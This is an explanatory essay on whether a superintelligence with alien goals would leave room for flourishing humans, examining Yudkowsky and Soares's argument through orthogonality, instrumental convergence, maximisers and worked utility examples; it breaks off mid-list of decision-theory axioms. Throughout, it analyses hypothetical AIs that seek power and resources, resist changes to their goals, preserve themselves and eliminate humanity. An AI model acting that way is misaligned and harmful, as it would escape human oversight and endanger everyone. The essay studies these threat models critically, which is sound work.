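# Would an AI with alien goals leave room for flourishing humans? The a priori argument and the dispute over whether it is obvious

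## The claim and the terms it uses

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that a superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds human intelligence, would kill everyone on Earth if anybody built it with methods like today's. In chapter 5, on what such an AI would want, they write that a future full of flourishing people is "not the best, most efficient way to fulfill ...", so an AI with such purposes wouldn't happen to create one. They say the chapter could, in a sense, end there, but they continue because people find the "bitter pill" hard to swallow. Critics reply that Yudkowsky and Soares are assuming what they need to show.

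The chapter opens with a parable about intelligent alien birds that evolved to feel, deeply and involuntarily, that a nest is "correct" when it holds a prime number of stones (a number divisible only by 1 and itself). *IABIED Book Review*, a long review of the book on the forum LessWrong, compares this feeling to the human reflex that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares continue the birds' conversation in *Orthogonality*, a page of the book's online supplement, where one bird explains that thirteen really is correct and nine really is incorrect, as answers to a question that birds are born asking. An alien that cares about other things doesn't disagree with the birds about thirteen, because it isn't asking that question.

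Humans are in that alien's position. Nobody counts the bricks in a house to check that the total is prime, so any prime total is luck. Roughly one in nine whole numbers around 10,000 is prime, so a house of about that many bricks has a fair chance of pleasing the birds. Unless somebody counts, the chance that all twenty houses on a street would please them is less than one in ten billion billion. On page 82, which a reader quotes in *IABIED misc discussion thread*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that most alien species wouldn't choose a civilisation of prime-numbered homes. They call this prediction an "easy call", like predicting that your next lottery ticket will lose. In the same way, they say, most powerful AIs made by anything like current methods would not choose a future of happy, free people.

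Yudkowsky has been making this case since at least 2008, when he published an early version of the parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he claimed that a future without goals reliably inherited from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Here, a "flourishing future" means one in which many people live free, healthy and worthwhile lives. Survival alone isn't enough, so a world where an AI keeps some humans alive in cages doesn't qualify. An "alien goal" is one that is not about human welfare and that no human chose.

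### Goals, scores and maximisers

The rest of the vocabulary comes mostly from decision theory, the study of how agents choose. An outcome is one way things could turn out. For a commuter deciding how to get home, "home at half past five, soaked" is one outcome and "home at six, dry" is another. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Say the commuter's rule gives 12 to walking home in dry weather, 9 to taking the bus and 4 to walking home in the rain. If the chance of rain is one half, walking has an expected score of ½ × 12 + ½ × 4 = 8, and the bus, at a certain 9, is better. In general, the expected score of an action *a* is

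EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where U(*o*) is the score of outcome *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The formula puts no limit on what the scores track. They could follow human happiness, or the number of correct nests.

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score high on some goal, as a satnav does when it looks for a quick route. A maximiser is an optimiser that always takes the option with the highest expected score, with no stopping point and no side constraints. Someone who buys the first warm coat they find under £100 has searched for a good coat without maximising anything. Someone maximising cheapness would keep trying shops for as long as they expected another visit to save more than it cost, and would steal the coat if that were cheaper. The stock example is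 the paperclip maximiser, which Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* describes as just choosing whichever action leads to the most paperclips. The definition doesn't settle whether any real AI is a maximiser or will become one.

Terminal goals are what an agent wants for its own sake, and instrumental goals are what it wants as a means. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls terminal goals "final", gives the example of a tax return. A typical person has no drive to fill one out, but she files it to avoid trouble that would interfere with things she cares about, such as her children or her garden. A goal can also exist without anyone writing it down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that one goal of mathematics is to discover mathematical truths, though the field never set itself that goal, and that observers infer such goals from what people do.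 When writers on this subject say that an AI "wants" something, they generally mean it in this thin sense, which leaves open whether the AI feels anything.

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI has and the goals its makers meant it to have. For example, a child told to tidy his room might shove everything under the bed because his goal is a room that looks tidy. *IABIED Book Review* describes a real case from 2022. Researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin in a video game, and in training they always put the coin at the end of the level. When they later placed the coin at random, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so nothing had pushed the AI towards the goal the researchers intended.

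### Bostrom's two theses

Two ideas stand behind the sentence in chapter 5, and both got their standard definitions in Bostrom's paper.

Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis to counter people's tendency to expect intelligent machines to have roughly human motives. Intelligence and terminal goals, he wrote, are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". This means that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any terminal goal. A superintelligence could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allowed for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a system that strongly wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself would not stay intelligent for long.

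Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, which is all the thesis requires. Objective moral truths would not refute the thesis either, even if anyone who fully grasped them had to act on them, because an excellent planner might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

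The creatures in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* make the opposite assumption. They care only about gathering pebbles into prime-numbered heaps, though they have never worked out that "prime" is the pattern. They are sure that a clever enough AI would see at a glance that a heap of 8 is wrong. One commenter on the story pointed out that a superintelligence would spot the pattern and so make no heaps of 8, provided its makers had told it to make "correct" heaps. That condition matters because an AI could know what its makers mean by "correct" and still not have correct heaps as its goal.

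The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, though people often read more into it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* says that the space of possible designs includes both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice, and it treats which of them anyone will build as a separate question. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that writers slide from this modest thesis to a much stronger one, on which we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation and should therefore think alignment extremely unlikely. That seems a fair warning about how to use the thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis itself, arguing that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. But Bostrom would accept much of this. He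 expects evolved aliens to care about food, injury and offspring, and he says that an artificial mind need not. How intelligence arose in animals is evidence about which minds are likely, but only weak evidence about which are possible.

If goals can be almost anything, it might seem that nobody could predict what a superintelligence would do. Bostrom proposed the instrumental convergence thesis as one way round that problem. There are some instrumental goals, he argued, whose attainment would raise the chance of success for a wide range of terminal goals in a wide range of situations, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

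- staying in existence
- keeping one's present terminal goals
- becoming smarter
- getting better technology
- getting more resources

Even a modest goal can lead to the last of these. An agent that maximises the probability that it has exactly 32 paperclips can always use more resources to recount them and check the count. Each check raises the probability by less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if it gives up nothing by acquiring and using more resources.

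*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a cautious conclusion from the two theses together. If agents with most possible terminal goals tend by default to pursue some instrumental goal, then we shouldn't be *extremely* confident, before deploying an agent, that it won't pursue that goal too. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that the outcome is an easy call.

Bostrom reached both theses without examining any superintelligence, because none existed. Philosophers call a claim a priori if people can know it by reasoning about the concepts involved, without observing anything. In the pebble story, a leader called Biko builds a heap of 91 pebbles and declares it correct. He is wrong because 91 is 7 × 13, and anyone can know this without seeing the heap. But a visitor would have to watch Biko's people to learn that they care about primes at all. An a priori claim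 about AI is therefore one that a person could establish without observing an AI. The sentence in chapter 5 sounds like such a claim, and part of it may well be one.

### Four claims in one sentence

Taken with the argument around it, the sentence contains at least four claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

1. The non-optimality claim: a flourishing future is not the outcome that scores highest on an alien goal.
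2. The exclusion claim: an AI able to get what it wants would therefore leave no flourishing people.
3. The alien-goals premise: an AI built by present methods would in fact have alien goals.
4. The no-value claim: a future shaped by such goals would contain almost nothing of worth.

Someone can accept non-optimality and reject exclusion. In *Is there not legitimate disagreement about this premise of IABI,ED?*, a forum discussion of this passage, one commenter calls the sentence "nearly tautological" once we have settled what "strange alien purposes" means, but says it is less clear whether some of those purposes might still be compatible with human flourishing. Many things survive without being the best use of the space they occupy. A railway company exists to run trains, and the foxes on its embankments don't help it do that, but it leaves them there because clearing them out isn't worth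 the trouble.

Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason why humans would not be like the foxes, and they appeal to instrumental convergence for one. Bostrom says in a footnote that humans might be threats to an AI and "certainly constitute physical resources". But an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them anyway, so the argument that it would exclude humans because they aren't optimal must also assume that it wouldn't care about them. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this in *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page of the online supplement, where they state separately that almost any problem has a more efficient solution than humans and that an AI probably won't care about people even slightly.

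Exclusion is a conditional claim about what would happen *if* a sufficiently powerful AI had alien goals, so a person can also accept it and deny that anyone will build such an AI. Another commenter in the same discussion says this is where sceptics disagree, because they don't accept that an AI trained on text written by humans will turn out weird and alien. Reasoning about concepts won't settle this disagreement, which is about what a particular kind of training produces. The alien-goals premise is therefore the most exposed to the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares offer "lengthy parables and analogies" where a reader would expect evidence. A parable about birds can show that an alien goal is conceivable, but not that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which developers train current models, will produce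 one.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, whose author was about to take a job at the AI company Anthropic, takes seriously the prospect of AIs with strange alien drives. It is nevertheless more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that such AIs might turn down chances to seize power over humans. It also calls relying on this "extremely dangerous", so it disagrees with them about how certain the disaster is, not about whether to worry.

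The remaining people accept every claim before the no-value claim, but not that one. *IABIED Book Review* calls them successionists. They think a misaligned superintelligence that wiped out humanity would be a successor species with its own values, as humans were to chimpanzees, and that its takeover would not be a catastrophe. Successionists can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the machine's goals and what it would do to us, but they disagree about whether the result would be bad. That depends partly on whether the machine would be conscious and partly on what makes a future worth having.

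## The argument that it follows almost by definition

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that non-optimality follows more or less from the meaning of the words when they remark that they could end the chapter after a single sentence. Whether it does depends on what "strange alien purposes" are.

Let X be the set of outcomes an AI can bring about, F the flourishing futures among them, and U the AI's utility function. Let M be the set of outcomes in X that nothing else in X outscores:

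M = { *x* in X : U(*x*) ≥ U(*y*) for every *y* in X }.

The non-optimality claim is that M and F have no member in common, or M ∩ F = ∅. (An AI has only so much matter and energy to arrange, so presumably some outcome does get the top score and M isn't empty.)

The claim would hold even if a flourishing future scored very well, because M excludes any outcome that scores below the best. The claim also depends on X. If an AI wants paperclips but can't yet run a factory by itself, the best outcome it can reach may well be one where it pays people decent wages to make them. Once it can build robots that do the work better, the best outcome no longer includes those people, even though the AI's goal hasn't changed. So the claim is about AIs with a great deal of power over the physical world, and it could be false of the same AI before it gains that power.

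### What "alien" could mean

On the weakest reading, an alien purpose is a goal you could describe completely without mentioning human welfare, such as the birds' goal of correct nests.

On a stronger reading, alien purposes are goals unrelated to human welfare, so a change in welfare alone doesn't affect how highly the AI scores an outcome. A goal can leave out welfare and still be related to it. An AI that wanted as many people as possible to be over a hundred years old, for example, would have some reason to keep people healthy. Even a goal unrelated to welfare can compete with it, just as someone who wants more parking spaces may cut down trees they have nothing against because they need the land.

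On the strongest reading, alien purposes are goals whose best outcomes contain no flourishing people. The claim that such goals leave no room for flourishing is then true by definition, but it doesn't tell anyone what an AI will do. The argument now depends on whether an AI would have such goals. This is harder to establish than on a weaker reading, because it would not be enough to show that training produces goals about something other than people.

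The complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares assume what they need to show has some force here. They would be equivocating if they used "alien" in the weak sense to predict what training produces and in the strong sense to work out the consequences. The forum commenter who called their sentence "nearly tautological" avoided that mistake by treating compatibility with flourishing as a separate question. According to the commenter, the book and its supplement don't argue for incompatibility, only that human flourishing is a "narrow, tricky target" that we are very unlikely to hit without much better understanding and control. This understates the supplement, which does try to argue from the weak sense of "alien" to the strong one.

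Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of the book, instead finds a tautology in how Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence. They define it as the work of predicting and steering the world, and the review objects that this makes every intelligent system a world-shaping agent by definition. Google Maps, for example, predicts your commute but can't drive your car. This may be a good objection to other parts of the book, but it doesn't apply to non-optimality, which concerns which outcomes score highest on a goal, not whether a system with that goal would act on it.

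### An AI that loves symmetry

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether an AI that cared about symmetry would look after people for that reason alone. They chose symmetry as a more neutral example than art. One could argue that it would, since human bodies are roughly symmetrical and people manufacture many car wheels, which are symmetrical too.

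But the atoms in a human body could form something more symmetrical, and the atoms in a civilisation could form factories that make symmetrical objects faster than people do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hopeful argument to the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in pods to generate heat and electricity, although there are better ways to generate both.

The argument requires only an outcome that the AI would prefer to every future in which humans flourish, and this doesn't have to be the outcome it would most prefer. In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend asking how you could get even more of something if it were all you truly cared about. They concede that your answer won't tell you what a superintelligence would do, since it might think of something better still. But a single such outcome is enough to show that the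 AI's most preferred future isn't one in which humans flourish. So they can be confident that the AI wouldn't choose a flourishing future, even though they have little idea what it would choose.

The disadvantage can be small. Suppose a tonne of matter scores 10 as crystals and 9 as part of a free human society. An AI that has R tonnes and leaves *r* of them to people scores

9*r* + 10(R − *r*) = 10R − *r*.

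Each tonne it leaves to people lowers its score by one point, so its best choice is *r* = 0. People get nothing, even though they are nine tenths as good as the best alternative. This assumes that the last tonne of crystals is worth as much as the first. An AI with a different utility function might leave a share for others.

Yudkowsky and Soares then grant, for the sake of argument, that the AI has a peculiar notion of symmetry by which humans score extremely well. Even then, the humans now alive aren't the most symmetrical possible. The AI could repeatedly clone the most symmetrical person it found, or engineer more symmetrical ones. It also wouldn't let them wander about, because it could keep more of them if it stored them in a way that used fewer resources.

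People already treat chickens this way. Hens are still the most efficient way to make eggs, so factory farms keep them, in very unpleasant conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. The hens of a thousand years ago laid too slowly, so farmers bred faster ones. They also bred chickens for meat, and some now grow breasts so large that they can't walk. Even cattle farmers who are on friendlier terms with their animals decide which of them mate. Startups are now trying to make beef without cows, and if they get good enough at it, there will be far fewer cows.

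The farm is the step in this argument that matters most for non-optimality. Yudkowsky and Soares want to show, in part, that the people alive today would be replaced, and cloning or engineering would be enough for that. But a world full of engineered, highly symmetrical people living free and happy lives would still be a flourishing future, however much we resented our replacements. That world is not in M because freedom and fun use up space and materials that could have gone into additional symmetrical humans.

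Welfare is often useful. Even a farmer who cares only about eggs has some reason to keep his hens healthy, because a hen too sick to lay earns him nothing. But he'll spend only as much on their health as he gets back in eggs. Chickens are treated better than that when someone with power cares about them. Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI might care about humans in the same way, but the caring wouldn't come from a preference for symmetry.

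### Simplicity, truth and curiosity

Nobody has proposed building a superintelligence that loves symmetry, but people have proposed goals that sound nicer and have the same problem.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped invent recurrent neural networks, is the main example in *Taking the AI's Perspective*. Simpler explanations are more often correct, and people tend to find simple things beautiful. A symmetrical face is simple because you can describe the left half and say the right half is its mirror image. As Yudkowsky and Soares tell it, Schmidhuber concluded that we should build superintelligent AIs whose overriding goal is to find simple explanations for everything they observe. He reasoned that such AIs would value humans as allies because we make science and art.

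They reply that the AI could build huge numbers of devices that each produce complicated-looking data from a simple starting number, called a seed, and then reveal the seed. Each time, the AI would get a new puzzle and a simple explanation, thousands or millions of times faster than by talking to people. Yudkowsky made this argument to Schmidhuber in a question session at a 2009 conference.

Schmidhuber's own account of the goal is subtler than "simplicity", so the reply needs to be checked against it. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), data is beautiful to an observer to the extent that the observer can compress it, and interestingness is the first derivative of beauty, or the rate at which compression improves. The curiosity drive therefore rewards *progress* in compression, and beauty the observer already knows is boring. One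 might hope that an AI with this drive would soon lose interest in the devices.

The counterexample probably fits the formal version of the goal even better than the informal one. A million random-looking decimal digits take about 3.3 million bits to store. Once the AI has the seed that generated them, it can replace them with the seed and a short program, perhaps a few thousand bits in all. That is a large gain in compression, and a device with a new seed would provide another.

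Schmidhuber's views on the danger are also more mixed than the supplement suggests. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he said he didn't think we should fear AIs much smarter than us, because most beings are mostly interested in those similar to themselves. By that reasoning, an AI would mostly be interested in other AIs, which gives us reason to expect it to ignore us rather than protect us. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he expected many users to give self-improving AIs goals that partly conflict with human ones, and he expected the laws of physics and the supply of resources to eventually determine the outcome.

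Elon Musk has made a similar case for curiosity since he launched his AI company, xAI. In July 2023, according to Shin (2023) in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, he argued that the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He doubted that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system were as interesting as we are. He called the idea an intuition and the best thing he could come up with, in a video covered by The News' *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*.

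If Musk is right about the asteroids, a flourishing future scores higher than a solar system of bare rock, but non-optimality concerns which future scores highest. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk had said that robots would be less interesting than people because they would all be the same, and Mowshowitz asked why an AI that minded this wouldn't make them different. Musk also suggested that anyone curious about the universe would want to know where humanity will go. Mowshowitz answered that this question is easiest to settle if humanity goes nowhere.

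The blogger Scott Alexander made the point more briefly in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and then run simulations that use few resources. It might also get bored. Alexander says scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments. Under some formal definitions of complexity, random noise is more complex than any human, so an AI with the wrong definition might prefer the noise.

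Giving an AI the goal of seeking truth would protect humans no better than making it curious. There are endless true arithmetic equations, and an AI can produce them without us. Even an AI that wanted the sort of truths humans tend to express wouldn't need to keep humans around to express them. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal. Musk himself came close to making an argument for this on the 2026 podcast, when he pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had to be truth-seeking for their work to succeed, and that people stuck in such a system will do physics inside it. If so, even human truth-seeking can succeed without much freedom.

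Musk was still defending the plan in October 2026, when Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) published extracts from a new interview. He expects a superintelligence to treat humans roughly as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. This is a more modest hope, and humans wouldn't obviously flourish in a reserve. Chimpanzees also have reserves largely because some people care about them, and the plan relied on curiosity to make that sort of caring unnecessary.

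Yudkowsky and Soares think people make this mistake because they consider only the options that would appeal to a human who liked simplicity or truth. They offer an experiment as evidence that other optimisers don't share our taste. Biologists had wondered why foxes didn't evolve to hunt less and so avoid running out of rabbits. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and his colleagues selected beetles as groups and bred some that kept their population growth in check. Some of these beetles got worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals with a preference for larvae, but none limited their growth by eating less.

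Yudkowsky and Soares say that the hypothesis that non-human optimisers produce humane results "has been tested, and found wanting". That is a broad conclusion to draw from an experiment on beetles. The experiment shows that one optimiser, natural selection, reached its target in ways no human planner would have liked. An AI trained on human writing might consider options in a more human order. Still, the argument from symmetry depends only on whether a better option exists, not on the beetle experiment.

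### Goals that might be exceptions

It's easy to defeat a goal like symmetry, so the argument needs testing on goals that give people a better chance.

Suppose the AI wants human laughter, and only laughter from a living human body counts. M then contains people rather than crystals. But the way to produce laughter with the fewest resources is probably to keep bodies in racks with electrodes in their brains. Farmers likewise need hens to get hens' eggs, yet many keep them in cages. You could rule out the racks by adding conditions, so that only unforced laughter counts, at a joke, among friends, from someone who could have been doing something else. With enough conditions, the best outcome may well be a flourishing future, but by then the goal has become a roundabout description of a good human life.

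Goals about relations with people are harder to dismiss, though one of the book's own examples is easy enough. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a chatbot called Mink that wants delighted users and ends up keeping humans in cages and making them chat. With one small complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills everybody. But an AI could instead want people to keep seeking out its company when they have real alternatives and it hasn't tampered with their minds. This goal doesn't mention welfare, but prisoners and people engineered to be devoted wouldn't count towards it. The AI's best outcome could be a flourishing future, or something near one (it might prefer people to be a bit lonely).

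An even simpler exception is an AI that wants to change as little on Earth as possible. If people would flourish when left alone, then they flourish in the outcome this AI most prefers.

So if "alien" only means that a goal doesn't mention human welfare, non-optimality does not hold for every alien goal. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since they only say "almost any problem". They could add that an AI that cares whether people choose freely already cares about people a little, and that nobody should expect to get such a goal by luck. That may be right, but it depends on how common the exceptions are, which can't be settled by definition.

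Many outcomes can satisfy the same goal equally well. An AI might want only a gold statue on the Moon at midnight on 1 January 2100, scoring every outcome with the statue 1 and every other outcome 0. M then contains an enormous variety of futures, many of them full of flourishing people, so non-optimality is, strictly speaking, false for this AI.

But an AI has to choose between actions without being certain how they will turn out. For this goal, the expected score of an action is the probability that the statue will be there. Say that probability is 0.999 if the AI leaves people free, since somebody might steal the statue, and 0.9999 if it gets rid of them. A maximiser would kill everyone for the extra 0.0009, even though a world with the statue scores the same whether or not it has people in it. Bostrom's paperclip-counter keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips for the same reason. An AI that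 thought 0.999 was good enough would have no such reason to harm anyone, but the goal itself doesn't determine which of these two AIs we would get.

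## What kind of optimiser the argument needs

A model train enthusiast could lay the most track by filling every room of his house, but most enthusiasts keep the kitchen clear because they also want to cook or already have enough track. Likewise, an AI might leave room for human flourishing even if a future without it would serve one of its goals best, because the AI might have other goals too or be satisfied with less.

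A maximiser that can bring about any outcome in X picks one from M. If non-optimality is true, M contains no flourishing futures, so exclusion follows directly. For any other AI, anyone arguing for exclusion must also show that people would be in the way and that the AI would bother to do something about it.

### What leaving people alone would cost

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people would be in the way of an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity and to sentient life in general. The AI could burn living things for energy to carry out its plans slightly sooner. Soares recalls calculating years earlier that burning a square metre of the living world releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. With that head start, the AI could launch its space probes earlier and reach a few galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise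 have carried out of range.

Soares argues that the AI would take our energy as well as the Sun's, even though the Sun holds vastly more. It would take both as long as each yields more energy than is used to collect it, much as a rich woman may still pick a £20 note off the pavement. Taking only the Sun's energy would still kill us. If the AI enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's light, Earth would freeze.

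People who have just built one superintelligence might also build another, which could be a serious rival to the first even if humans alone were no match for it. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to monitor them all, or to build everything to withstand whatever they made next. Being useful wouldn't protect us for long either. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and he says the remaining ones are here because some people enjoy having them.

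Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month, which he also considered a minuscule loss. As for rivals, he thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious inconvenience from humans to well under one in a billion. Another commenter added that running several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would take few resources compared with feeding that human.

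Christiano still thought an AI takeover had roughly a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths, but mostly for other reasons, such as war between AIs. An AI at war with others might wreck the planet to get ahead by a couple of days. That lead would hardly change what AIs as a whole can gather in the long run, but it could decide which of them wins. Soares replied that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. He also repeated that his post was only about an AI that doesn't care about us at all.

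Within that limit, I think he is right that leaving room for people would use some of the AI's resources, and for a maximiser with no other concerns, any loss is reason enough not to do it. But if the loss is only a trillionth of what the AI has, almost any other feature of its goal could change its decision.

### Five ways to divide the universe

Suppose an AI controls all resources. It leaves a share *h* to people and spends the rest, 1 − *h*, on some alien aim such as making crystals. Let ε be a weight of one billionth. Here are five goals such an AI might have, and the share each leaves to people.

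| What the AI maximises | Share left to people |
|---|---|
| 1 − *h* | 0 |
| (1 − *h*) + ε*h* | 0 |
| ln(1 − *h*) + ε ln *h* | ε/(1 + ε), about a billionth |
| min(1 − *h*, 0.9) + ε*h* | 0.1 |
| 1 − *h*, subject to a rule that *h* is at least a billionth | a billionth |

An AI that maximises 1 − *h* cares only about crystals, so people get nothing. Adding ε*h* makes it care about people a little, but they still get nothing because the last unit of crystals is worth as much to it as the first. The same happened in the earlier example, where a tonne left to people scored 9 and a tonne of crystals scored 10. If ε were above 1, the AI would give people everything.

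The logarithm, ln, changes this because it gives diminishing returns. Going from one tonne to two raises ln by as much as going from a million tonnes to two million. To find the best share, set the slope of the score to zero:

−1/(1 − *h*) + ε/*h* = 0, so *h* = ε(1 − *h*), and therefore *h* = ε/(1 + ε).

A billionth may sound like nothing, but a billionth of the Sun's output is about twice all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

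The logarithm favours people, though, because it falls without limit as *h* approaches zero. This AI would therefore give up almost any amount of crystal rather than leave people with nothing. With a gentler curve, such as (1 − *h*) + ε√*h*, the best share is ε²/4, or a quarter of a billionth of a billionth. How much diminishing returns help people therefore depends on how steeply the returns diminish.

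Under the goal with "min", further crystals add nothing to the score once crystals have 90% of everything. The AI therefore gives the last tenth to people, the only other thing it cares about, even though they have the same tiny weight as before. This assumes that the AI is sure of its 90%. If it feared losing some crystals to an accident, it might keep the last tenth in reserve, just as the AI that wanted a statue on the Moon might kill everyone for a slightly better chance of having one.

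Under the rule, people get a billionth of everything, even though the AI puts no weight on them. The AI follows the rule and turns the rest into crystals.

Christiano's argument also suggests that an AI might give a single bonus *b* to any future in which humanity survives, rather than valuing each unit of resources that people own. If keeping humanity alive takes a share *c* of the resources, the AI scores 1 − *c* + *b* if it does so and 1 if it doesn't. It therefore spares us whenever *b* is greater than *c*. For example, a bonus of a billionth is a thousand times larger than a share of a trillionth. If *b* is negative, the AI scores higher when humanity doesn't survive. This is why he thought that tiny preferences for or against human survival would matter more than the resources needed to keep us alive.

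The shape of a goal matters as much as its content. The weighted sum, the logarithms and the cap all describe an AI that cares about crystals and people, with the same weight on people, but the first leaves us nothing, the second a billionth of the universe and the third a tenth. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need an AI that never runs out of uses for resources, keeps no rule that protects people, and gives people either no weight or a weight that loses every trade-off against its other goals. These examples don't show that a real AI would put any weight on us, or that people with a share of the universe would flourish, since an AI could use that share to keep them in cages.

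### Pseudo-agents and short-term goals

Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), doubts that AIs would be much like maximisers. She accepts that maximisers tend to seek control over everything, but denies that every system with a goal does. A system can tend to bring about an outcome in many situations without taking every opportunity to do so. She uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards a goal without maximising a utility function.

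Strictly speaking, everything that has goals is a pseudo-agent, humans included, because exact maximisation would take more computation than any physical thing can do. The argument therefore depends on how close an AI would come to exact maximisation. Grace imagines a range of thermostats. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off, and a cleverer one also opens the windows. A system far along the range upgrades your house, buys research, influences your culture and builds a vast mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

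She thinks many useful machines could be near the modest end. You might build a robot out of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move north", that together reliably tidy a house. It wouldn't look for strange new ways to make the house tidier. It also wouldn't try to become a better maximiser, because it has no reflex for thinking about self-improvement.

Something can serve a goal without maximising it, as that robot does, but the robot isn't much like the AIs that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about. People want AIs to cure diseases nobody can cure. A list of reflexes written in advance won't contain those cures, so an AI would have to search for them. But an optimiser needn't be a maximiser, so demand for capable AI is a stronger reason to expect powerful optimisers than to expect maximisers.

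Grace also argues that the market may favour milder AI over maximisers. If maximisers cause havoc whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to avoid them. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She imagines an AI that plans and forecasts to make Walmart profitable, but doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its makers didn't design it to behave that way.

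I find this only partly reassuring, because customers avoid the damage that they can see and that affects them. Grace concedes that some of the harm will fall on other people, so the market will probably produce AIs that are more agent-like than would be best for society. And if an AI behaved well until it was powerful enough not to need customers, they would have had no reason to switch to a less agent-like product.

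Grace also argues that even a true maximiser has little reason to take over the universe if its goal is about the near future. Someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the game gathering money to invest in better chess. Humans often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so there may be limited demand for AIs with very long-term goals. She allows that training for short-term goals might produce long-term ones anyway.

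A deadline protects people better than impatience does. Suppose an AI gives each year 5% less weight than the year before, so that a year a century from now counts for about 0.6% as much as this one. If its resources grow by 10% a year, it will have nearly 14,000 times as much by then. Even at 0.6% weight, that is worth about 80 times what it has now, so it would do better to wait and expand. The chess player's goal expires when the game ends, so growth after that is worth nothing to her.

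### Would capable AIs become maximisers anyway?

Many people who accept that early AIs may be pseudo-agents expect later ones to become maximisers, because agents that aren't maximisers supposedly throw away things they value. The standard example is a money pump, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson examines at length in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose you prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. You have a cup of tea, and you pay me a penny to swap it for cocoa. You pay another penny to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. You now have the tea you started with and threepence less, and I can offer you the same trades again.

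A capable AI presumably wouldn't let anyone do this to it. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one character cites theorems by which a system acts like an agent if you can't pump resources out of it. The other accepts only that such a system is "agent-like with respect to you". That qualification seems sensible, since something cleverer than you might still be able to exploit the system.

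The theorem people most often have in mind is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and it says that an agent's preferences fit the expected-score formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
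- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the lottery is the same.
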